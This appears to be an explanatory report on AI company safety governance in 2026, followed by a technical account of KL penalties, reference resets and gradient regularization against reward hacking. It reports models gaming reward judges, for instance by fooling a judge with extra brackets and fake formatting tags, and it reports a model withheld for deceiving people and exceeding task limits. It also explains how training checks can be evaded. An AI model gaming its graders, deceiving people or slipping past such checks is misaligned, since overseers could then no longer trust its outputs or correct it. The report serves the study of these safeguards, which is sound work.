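The policy does not require Anthropic to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when a company would be under the most pressure to cut corners. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause anyway.

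Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

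The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and the most likely reason is a close competitor. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, and the companies that copied its first policy may weaken theirs in the same way.

Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite, published its reasons and needed its board's approval, so the change was not incremental drift in the usual sense. NASA, by contrast, kept a no-debris requirement on paper while flying despite debris. But Anthropic's rule was also becoming more likely to impose further duties on the company. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and crossing it would have triggered those duties.

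Anthropic also did not justify the change with evidence that its models were less dangerous than it had thought. In the earlier example of the cooling pump, a good reason to loosen the limit was a test showing that the vessel could survive for longer. Anthropic instead cited its competitors, and conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". That may still be a good reason, since a pause that gives the lead to a careless company might not make anyone safer. The change is probably best described as an open revision made in good faith, under the kind of pressure that produces drift.

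### A yardstick that can move

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report explains how the company's protections have changed since the previous one, which is a comparison with recent practice. It also compares the models with the recommendations for the whole industry. These recommendations are closer to a fixed standard, although Anthropic expects them to change significantly.

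A report may also argue that a model is acceptable because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If several companies reasoned this way, each could truthfully report that it had added little to the danger while the total kept rising. To guard against this, Anthropic has to acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, and its board and trustees have to approve the report if the comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in the decision.

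The definition of a "highly capable" model determines when Anthropic's promises to delay can apply and when a heavily redacted report must undergo outside review. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that a model would not qualify if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

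Suppose AI doubles what researchers can do, but other sources of progress shrink enough that the overall pace stays the same. A reader of version 3.0 might have thought this crossed the threshold, but under version 3.4 it clearly does not. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not a steady trend. This is a reasonable technical argument, but someone who compares only consecutive versions could miss how far the definition has narrowed.

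These requirements are also much harder to check than a pressure test. Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It asks instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Whoever decides whether an argument is strong enough therefore has a lot of power.

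At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and approves models for release. The chief executive is responsible for the company's commercial success, so the two are not an independent technical authority. The board must approve any changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request an outside review and to approve or reject the reviewers, so not every revision has loosened the policy.

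### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior executives approve or reject the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversees these decisions.

On paper, the committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and its sole duty is to the nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes these terms among the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won when they allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

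Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Most of the advisory boards described earlier can't claim as much, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who was not also on the company's board, although the agreements required a second within a year of the restructuring. Like Boeing's safety committee, this one probably depends heavily on what the company's managers tell it. It is not known whether anyone told its members about the security failures that preceded OpenAI's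 most serious incident, in July 2026.

OpenAI's written standard has also lagged behind its models. The company last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level of danger. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, by September it had not done so and was improvising Astra's safeguards.

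A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, carries more legal weight than the Preparedness Framework but has a narrower scope. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May to explain how the company meets new laws in California and Europe. It mainly covers models used outside the company and applies to internal models only in some cases, yet the July incident happened during internal testing. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain replies that California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it is doubtful how firmly the company will keep promises made only in the Preparedness Framework.

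### The pauses and the withheld model

After the July incident, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 but held back some smaller experiments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. In September it paused training of its latest models again.

OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model had scored poorly on tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, and it was more likely than earlier models to deceive people and to exceed the limits of a task.

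The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than a policy document, because before any harm to the public could occur, OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for this but argued that a private company should not make such decisions. OpenAI appeared to have decided alone, so a future management could presumably decide differently.

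The pauses are weaker evidence because they came after things had gone wrong. Not For Private Gain recounts that one OpenAI employee admitted "related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff had seen warnings and carried on, much as NASA did with foam. A rule that stopped work at the first unexplained escape from a test environment would have been stricter than deciding to stop after an attack on another company.

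### How employees can object

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of its safety policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one recipient is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. An expanded procedure, introduced internally in February 2026, also lets employees make informal inquiries.

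This procedure deals with breaches of the policy. An engineer who thinks managers followed every step and still reached a dangerous conclusion disagrees with them but has no breach to report. The policy does not give that engineer a joint paper, a written decision and a right of appeal, as NASA's process does. Staff can comment on draft risk reports, and the chief executive, the board and the trustees receive their comments. Version 3.0 also required a separate group of internal reviewers, but the policy has since dropped that requirement. Version 3.0 had turned some requirements into goals, and missing a goal may not count as a breach, so employees may now have fewer failures to report.

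California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected some whistleblowers since January 1, 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at companies developing the most powerful models. This excludes many employees, including engineers who come across a danger but do not work on safety. Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

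A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows another possible gap. The company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. The act does not list private evaluators among the people to whom employees may report, so it might not protect such contact even if the two men are right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the firings could discourage objections whatever the reason for them.

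### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine a model mostly after it was finished. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. It wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

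Anthropic has begun to keep the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work with employee-like access. The French news site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* described the terms. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. They generally cannot see customer data, privileged legal discussions or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR can publicly object if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

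METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it less dependent on the companies it examines.

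Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie.

OpenAI has agreed to less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations on November 16. METR will study misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded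 Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes and chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering, and Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work.

The fourth organization, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes. This could give the committee's part-time members an independent source of evidence. However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally,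 the models the public knows least about.

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, so the company may still come closer to meeting the pledge.

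### Voluntary and compulsory checks

President Donald Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to technology executives on September 29, 2026. Companies that signed it pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. CNBC reported that the accord left open who would pay evaluators, how much access they would get and to whom they would report. Earlier history suggests that whether a board has much effect depends on these details. INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, could rely on an insurer and a regulator to act on its findings, while the accord gives evaluators no such support.

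Illinois's SB 315 brings outside audits into state law. A legal duty would stop a company from ending an inconvenient review, but auditors would still need good access and independence from the companies that hire them.

Government can also act after incidents occur. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over a series of incidents, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A court can compel OpenAI to produce documents that the company could refuse to show an evaluator.

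The table lists separately what the companies and lawmakers have promised, what was operating by late November 2026, and what had faced a real test by then.

| Safeguard | Promised | Operating | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delays | A delay if it leads or if all rivals are careful | In the policy since February | No known case |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Power to require safeguards or halt a release | Reviews models | Two formal delays, with few details |
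| OpenAI's own restraint | Adequate safeguards before release | Pauses and a cancelled release in 2026 | Yes, but OpenAI judged itself |
| California's whistleblower law | Protection for some safety staff | In force since January | No known ruling |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Employee-like access | METR's team began in October | No known dispute over findings |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Access to match Anthropic's | Narrower pilots agreed in November | Too early |
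| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Companies arrange their own | No means of enforcement |

The embedded evaluators will face a real test when they find something that should delay a profitable model. Readers of their reports can then see whether the company let them publish the finding, how much of the evidence it removed, and whether it released the model anyway.

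## Anchoring a model to a reference policy during training

Evaluators and safety committees oversee the companies that build AI models. During training, developers can also discourage a model from moving too far from a saved copy of an earlier version.

A language model gives each possible output a probability, and machine-learning researchers call the rule that assigns these probabilities a policy. After a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that a scoring system rates highly more likely.

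Developers cannot write a formula for what they want, such as an accurate and helpful summary, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, either answer is equally likely to be preferred, and with a gap of 2, the higher-scoring answer has an 88 percent chance. In mathematics, the score can instead come from a short program that checks the final answer, or from another language model acting as a judge.

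All these scoring systems make mistakes, and training makes high-scoring answers more common even when the scores are wrong. A model can therefore raise the proxy reward without serving the designers' goals, which researchers call reward hacking.

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, which typically came from the language model before reinforcement learning. Developers keep a copy of that earlier model, called the reference policy, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model in training departs from it. They hope this keeps the model producing answers that the reward model can score reliably.

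### The penalized objective

Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model in training gives to an output *y*, and *q*(*y*) for the probability under the reference policy. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty is large when the model often produces outputs that were very rare under the reference. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, a model that produces it half the time has a KL of about 6.2, while a model that produces it 1 percent of the time has a KL of about 0.08. Occasional misbehavior adds little to the penalty because the measure weights each departure by how often it happens.

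Training then aims to maximize the average reward minus β times the divergence:

E[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(*p*‖*q*)

Here *r*(*y*) is the proxy reward, the average is over the model's own outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

The policy that maximizes this expression has a simple form. Multiply each reference probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β), then divide by the total *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1:

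*p*\*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ *q*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives *r*(*y*) = β ln[*p*\*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] + β ln *Z*. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

β ln *Z* − β KL(*p*‖*p*\*)

The first term does not depend on the model. The second is zero when *p* equals *p*\* and negative for any other policy, so no other policy does better.

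For example, suppose one output has a reference probability of 1 percent and a reward of 1, while all the others have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the best policy produces that output 0.01*e*/(0.01*e* + 0.99), or 2.7 percent, of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.6 percent of the time. The penalty therefore does not rule out any output that the reference policy might produce. If the proxy reward for a bad output is large enough compared with β, the best policy produces it almost always.

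The formula also shows that two outputs with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. So the penalty helps preserve any bad habit in the reference policy that the reward does not detect.

### Why limiting each step does not limit the total

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also limit how much the policy can change in a single update. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that these limits keep the model close to the policy that generated the latest data, so that the algorithm's estimates of which actions are better stay reliable. The limits make training more stable but do not keep the model near its starting point.

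Suppose a policy draws a single number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each update moves the mean by 0.1. The KL divergence between two of these distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so each update has a KL of 0.005. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10 and the KL from the starting point is 50. The KLs of the individual updates add up to only 0.5, so a developer who relied on that sum would underestimate the divergence from the starting point by a factor of 100. Half of the final policy's draws would be above 10, a value the original policy would exceed less than once in 10²³ draws.

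If each step went up or down at random, the mean would typically end up about 1 away from where it began, and the average KL would be only 0.5. But a reward that keeps favoring the same kind of output pushes the steps in the same direction, so they add up. A penalty on the distance from the original policy counteracts this, because each further step in that direction increases the penalty by more than the last.

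### How far a model can usefully move

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard description of this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model and treated its scores as the truth against which to compare the proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, which they called overoptimization. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. This suggests that the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

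Later work found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used the language model GPT-4 to judge the results. They fitted quality to the formula *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* are constants. Quality rises while *d* is small, then falls as the logarithm grows. The models tended to write longer answers, but correcting for length did not remove the effect.

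Neither result establishes how large a divergence a developer should allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how this limit depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, supplied the gold scores. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, obtained up to 300,000 comparisons, and used these to train smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

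The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. Choosing the best of *N* responses illustrates why. If response quality is normally distributed, the best response is roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above average, and *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* responses, so a larger KL budget cannot make up for too few comparisons.

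More data therefore justifies only a little more movement away from the reference policy. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 to the useful KL budget, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on quality by only about 40 percent. These figures are a guide rather than a safe limit. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, and the experiments selected or reweighted the reference model's responses instead of training a new policy by reinforcement learning. The gold model is also only a substitute for human judgment.

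### Moving the reference

In long training runs, the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy can grow as the model improves, until it outweighs the reward and learning stalls. One remedy is a reference reset, which replaces the reference policy with the current model partway through training. This drops the penalty to zero, so the model can start changing again.

In theory, this has the same effect as weakening the penalty. If the first stage reaches the best policy, each output's probability is proportional to *q*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β). The second stage uses that policy as its reference and multiplies in another factor of exp(*r*(*y*)/β). After *k* stages the probability is proportional to *q*(*y*) exp(*k r*(*y*)/β), the same as after a single stage with a penalty of β/*k*.

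The table continues the earlier example, in which β = 1 and one output has a reference probability of 1 percent and a reward of 1.

| Stages completed | Probability of the rewarded output | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |

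A developer who checked only the distance from the latest reference would never see a figure above 0.13, even though the output had become 60 times as common. Periodic reviews that compare a plant with last year's practice miss cumulative drift in the same way. After ten stages the model would produce the output 99.6 percent of the time. The resets have helped if the output is a good answer, but if the reward model has overrated it, they have removed most of the protection that the original penalty gave.

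Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who train image generators, point out in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that a fixed reference becomes a poor guide as training progresses, while a moving reference that follows the model too closely allows drift and can worsen reward hacking. They use a moving reference to guide each update and a second penalty to tie the model to the original pretrained version. The strength of this penalty varies with the reward, so that the model can learn quickly at first without exploiting flaws in the reward later. They report less reward hacking, which they checked with image-quality measures not used in training.

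### What resets did in experiments

Experiments on language models gave a result that the theory did not predict. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to summarize Reddit posts, usually resetting the reference policy every 200 training steps. As in the 2022 work, a larger reward model supplied the gold scores. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

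| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the models considerably and made almost no difference to the fourth. With the smaller Pythia model, resets beat every fixed value of β tested.

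Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets help only because they weaken the penalty. They compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06, which should be equivalent after five stages. Near the point where they expected the runs to match, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. They also kept the original reference and lowered β to a half, a third and so on of its initial value at the times when they would have reset the reference. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

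The equivalence describes where training would end if each stage reached its best possible policy. Real training makes many small adjustments and stops short of that point. The two runs had different gold scores, so they must have reached different policies.

Ackermann and colleagues think the difference lies in how steeply the reward changes around the policy. Suppose two answers mean almost the same thing, but a judge scores one much higher because of its formatting. If true quality changes smoothly, the judge must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a narrow peak in the proxy reward is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error than one on a broad plateau, where small changes barely affect the score.

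The gradient norm measures how strongly the average reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters. In a run with resets, the norm rose at the start of each stage and fell after the reward had leveled off. As it fell, the policy moved to a flatter region and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next stage started from that region, and the new reference kept the policy near it. A weaker penalty tied to the original model would not have done so. Longer stages generally worked better, which fits this account, but they also made training more expensive.

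The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is partly correlational, since steepness and reward-model error fell together. The mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model outputs discrete words. And a reward model could be wrong across a broad region where the reward is flat, in which case the gradient would not reveal the error.

Resets were less useful for teaching models to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, supplied the preferences and judged the results. The largest model did better with the fixed reference, with a win rate of 52.8 percent compared with 49.2 percent with resets. The fixed reference was also slightly better for the middle model, while resets had a small advantage for the smallest. The researchers repeated the whole process two more times for the middle model, and resets outperformed every other method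 in the run with the most accurate reward model. This suggests that moving the reference is safer when the reward model is more accurate.

### Penalizing steepness directly

If flat regions matter most, training can aim for them without a reference policy. Gradient regularization does this by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the reward. The algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the parameters so that the slope becomes gentler. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds the model took to generate its answers.

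Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularization did best at all three model sizes in the main instruction-following test. They also trained models on grade-school arithmetic problems, where either a program checked whether the answer was correct or a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, given the correct answer, rated the response from 1 to 5. The table shows the true accuracy on problems the models had not trained on.

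| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the 1.5B model trained with a judge lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, so the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then declined. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so it may also serve as a warning.

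The KL penalty kept the 1.5B model from collapsing, which is one of the clearest demonstrations of the penalty's value. It is less certain that gradient regularization works better than the penalty. The researchers did not tune β for the arithmetic runs, and a better setting might have narrowed the gap. They repeated the 0.5B runs three times but reported no spread across repeated runs for the 1.5B model. All these models are much smaller than commercial ones, and larger models may exploit a judge in different ways.

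### When there is no good reference

The penalty is useful only if the reference policy behaves well enough to be worth staying near. That is often true of a language model that has already learned from good answers, but many other systems have no such starting point. For example, a traffic control system rewarded for high average speed might make the cars it controls block highway on-ramps to keep traffic moving. Tying the cars to an earlier policy that drives badly would make them drive badly in other ways.

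*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a mediocre reference policy differently, to help correct a flawed reward. The method trains a policy on the flawed reward, then asks for preferences between examples of that policy's behavior and the reference policy's. From these preferences it learns a correction, which mainly lowers the reward for actions that the flawed reward overrated. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives tested, with substantially fewer comparisons. However, the preferences came from simulated judges, and real people may be less consistent.

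### When reward errors are extreme

The penalty can also fail even with a good reference policy if the proxy reward has extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues distinguish light-tailed rewards, such as normally distributed ones, from heavy-tailed rewards, where enormous values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

In the earlier example with a normal distribution, raising the average reward by 10 required a KL of 50. Now suppose the chance of a reward above *t* under the reference policy is 1/*t*³, for any *t* above 1. A model could raise its average by more than 10 by earning a reward above 1,000 once in every 100 tries, with a KL of 0.15. It could raise its average at least as much by earning a reward above a million once in every 100,000 tries, with a KL of about 0.0003. With ever rarer and larger rewards, the average can grow without limit while the KL shrinks toward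 zero.

If these extreme rewards are errors, the model gains nothing of real value. It behaves like the reference almost all the time and occasionally produces something that the reward model greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. But they also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality increase without limit.

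To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two openly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-generated texts, then searched for strings that earned unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that used the best string 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. A stronger search might still find worse cases. The proof shows only that harmful low-divergence policies exist, not that training would reach them.

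Overoptimization occurs in practice despite the light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because errors are often related to true quality. The features that lead a reward model to overrate an answer, such as padding or flattery, may also make the answer worse. In that case their reassuring result does not apply, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

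Developers can rule out extreme rewards by capping the score. But this can distort the goal when large values are real, as with a trading system whose rare huge losses matter more than its results on ordinary days.

### When the reference only imitates people

The reference policy for a language model is usually a prediction of what people would write, and a predictor has to allow for things it has not seen. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, in unfamiliar situations, this undermines the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

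Suppose a predictor imitates people who would never take some harmful action. Because the predictor is uncertain about this, it gives the action a small probability. A new policy can then take the action slightly more often with very little increase in its KL divergence from the predictor. Its KL divergence from the people's own behavior is infinite, because they never take the action. Keeping a policy close to a good imitation of people therefore does not guarantee that it stays close to the people themselves.

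Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to whole plans, using an idealized predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each program that imitates people well, there is another that behaves identically until some new event and then switches to maximizing the reward. Both fit the past data equally well because the event has not happened yet, so the predictor can favor the first program only because it is shorter.

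If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second version keeps at least about one-millionth of the first version's weight. The total KL from adopting the reward-maximizing plan after the event is then at most about 14. A real description of such a plan would need many more bits, which would raise this limit, but the limit would not grow with the length of the plan. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

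The result concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, combined with a reward-maximizer much more capable than the models of 2024. To check its relevance, the researchers trained a policy with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviors a very low probability, and the trained policy exploited this. The researchers described the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

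Replacing KL with another measure may not help. Cohen and colleagues show that one common alternative, total variation distance, does much worse even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. They propose using a different reference, an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the method requires too much computation to run exactly, and they had no practical version to test.

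### Lost learning, and training without the penalty

Even when the penalty works, it can prevent a model from learning something useful, because it applies to good changes as well as bad ones. When a program checked its answers in the arithmetic experiments, the 0.5B model reached 52.1 percent without the penalty but only 44.2 percent with it. The program rarely marked a wrong answer as right, so the penalty gave little protection.

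This helps explain why some developers have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the 2025 reports on two openly available models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, describe reinforcement learning without it for tasks with rule-based rewards. The developers of another, Kimi K2, kept it. The choice probably depends on how answers are scored. A program that checks a final answer does not become less accurate when the model's style changes, but a reward model or a judge might.

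Rule-based rewards can still push training in the wrong direction. Developers often add points for correct formatting, which is easier to learn than mathematics. Without regularization, the smaller arithmetic model concentrated on these points, which hurt its accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the unregularized model's accuracy on the most difficult group rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 percent by step 1,000 as training continued to favor easier questions. With gradient regularization, accuracy on that group reached 16.2 percent. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but a developer who tracked only the total reward would not have seen the decline.

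## Comparing checks in training with institutional remedies

A developer who watches only the training reward is much like a shuttle manager who asks only whether the latest damage resembles earlier damage. Both need a standard that does not shift along with what they are judging. The table pairs each institutional remedy with the training checks most like it.

| Check | Compares with | Can it stop the process? | What it can notice | Who can weaken it |
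|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | Written requirements | Yes, by refusing a waiver | Departures that engineers report or auditors find | Senior leaders, through budgets and reorganization |
| KL penalty | A saved earlier model | No, it sets a price | Changes in how often outputs appear | The training team, by lowering β or moving the reference |
| Dissent channel | The objector's own judgment | Sometimes | Whatever worries someone enough to object | Managers who punish or ignore objectors |
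| Several reward models | One another's scores | Usually not, it lowers the reward | Errors the models do not share | Whoever picks the models and combines the scores |
| Review of accepted risks | The original standard and its reasons | Yes, if reviewers can let a waiver lapse | Accumulated change | Whoever can revise the standard |
| Held-out test with rollback | Problems kept out of training | Yes, if a falling score triggers it | Worse results on similar problems | Whoever picks the test and the trigger |
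| Fresh human labels | People's judgments of new outputs | No, they correct the reward | Overrated outputs that people recognize | Whoever sets the labeling budget and instructions |
| External board | Its members' own standards | Rarely | What the organization lets it see | Whoever pays for it and grants access |
| Judges outside the training team | Their own scores | Only if someone acts on them | Gaps between their scores and the training reward | Whoever decides whether to consult them |

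### The reference policy and the technical authority

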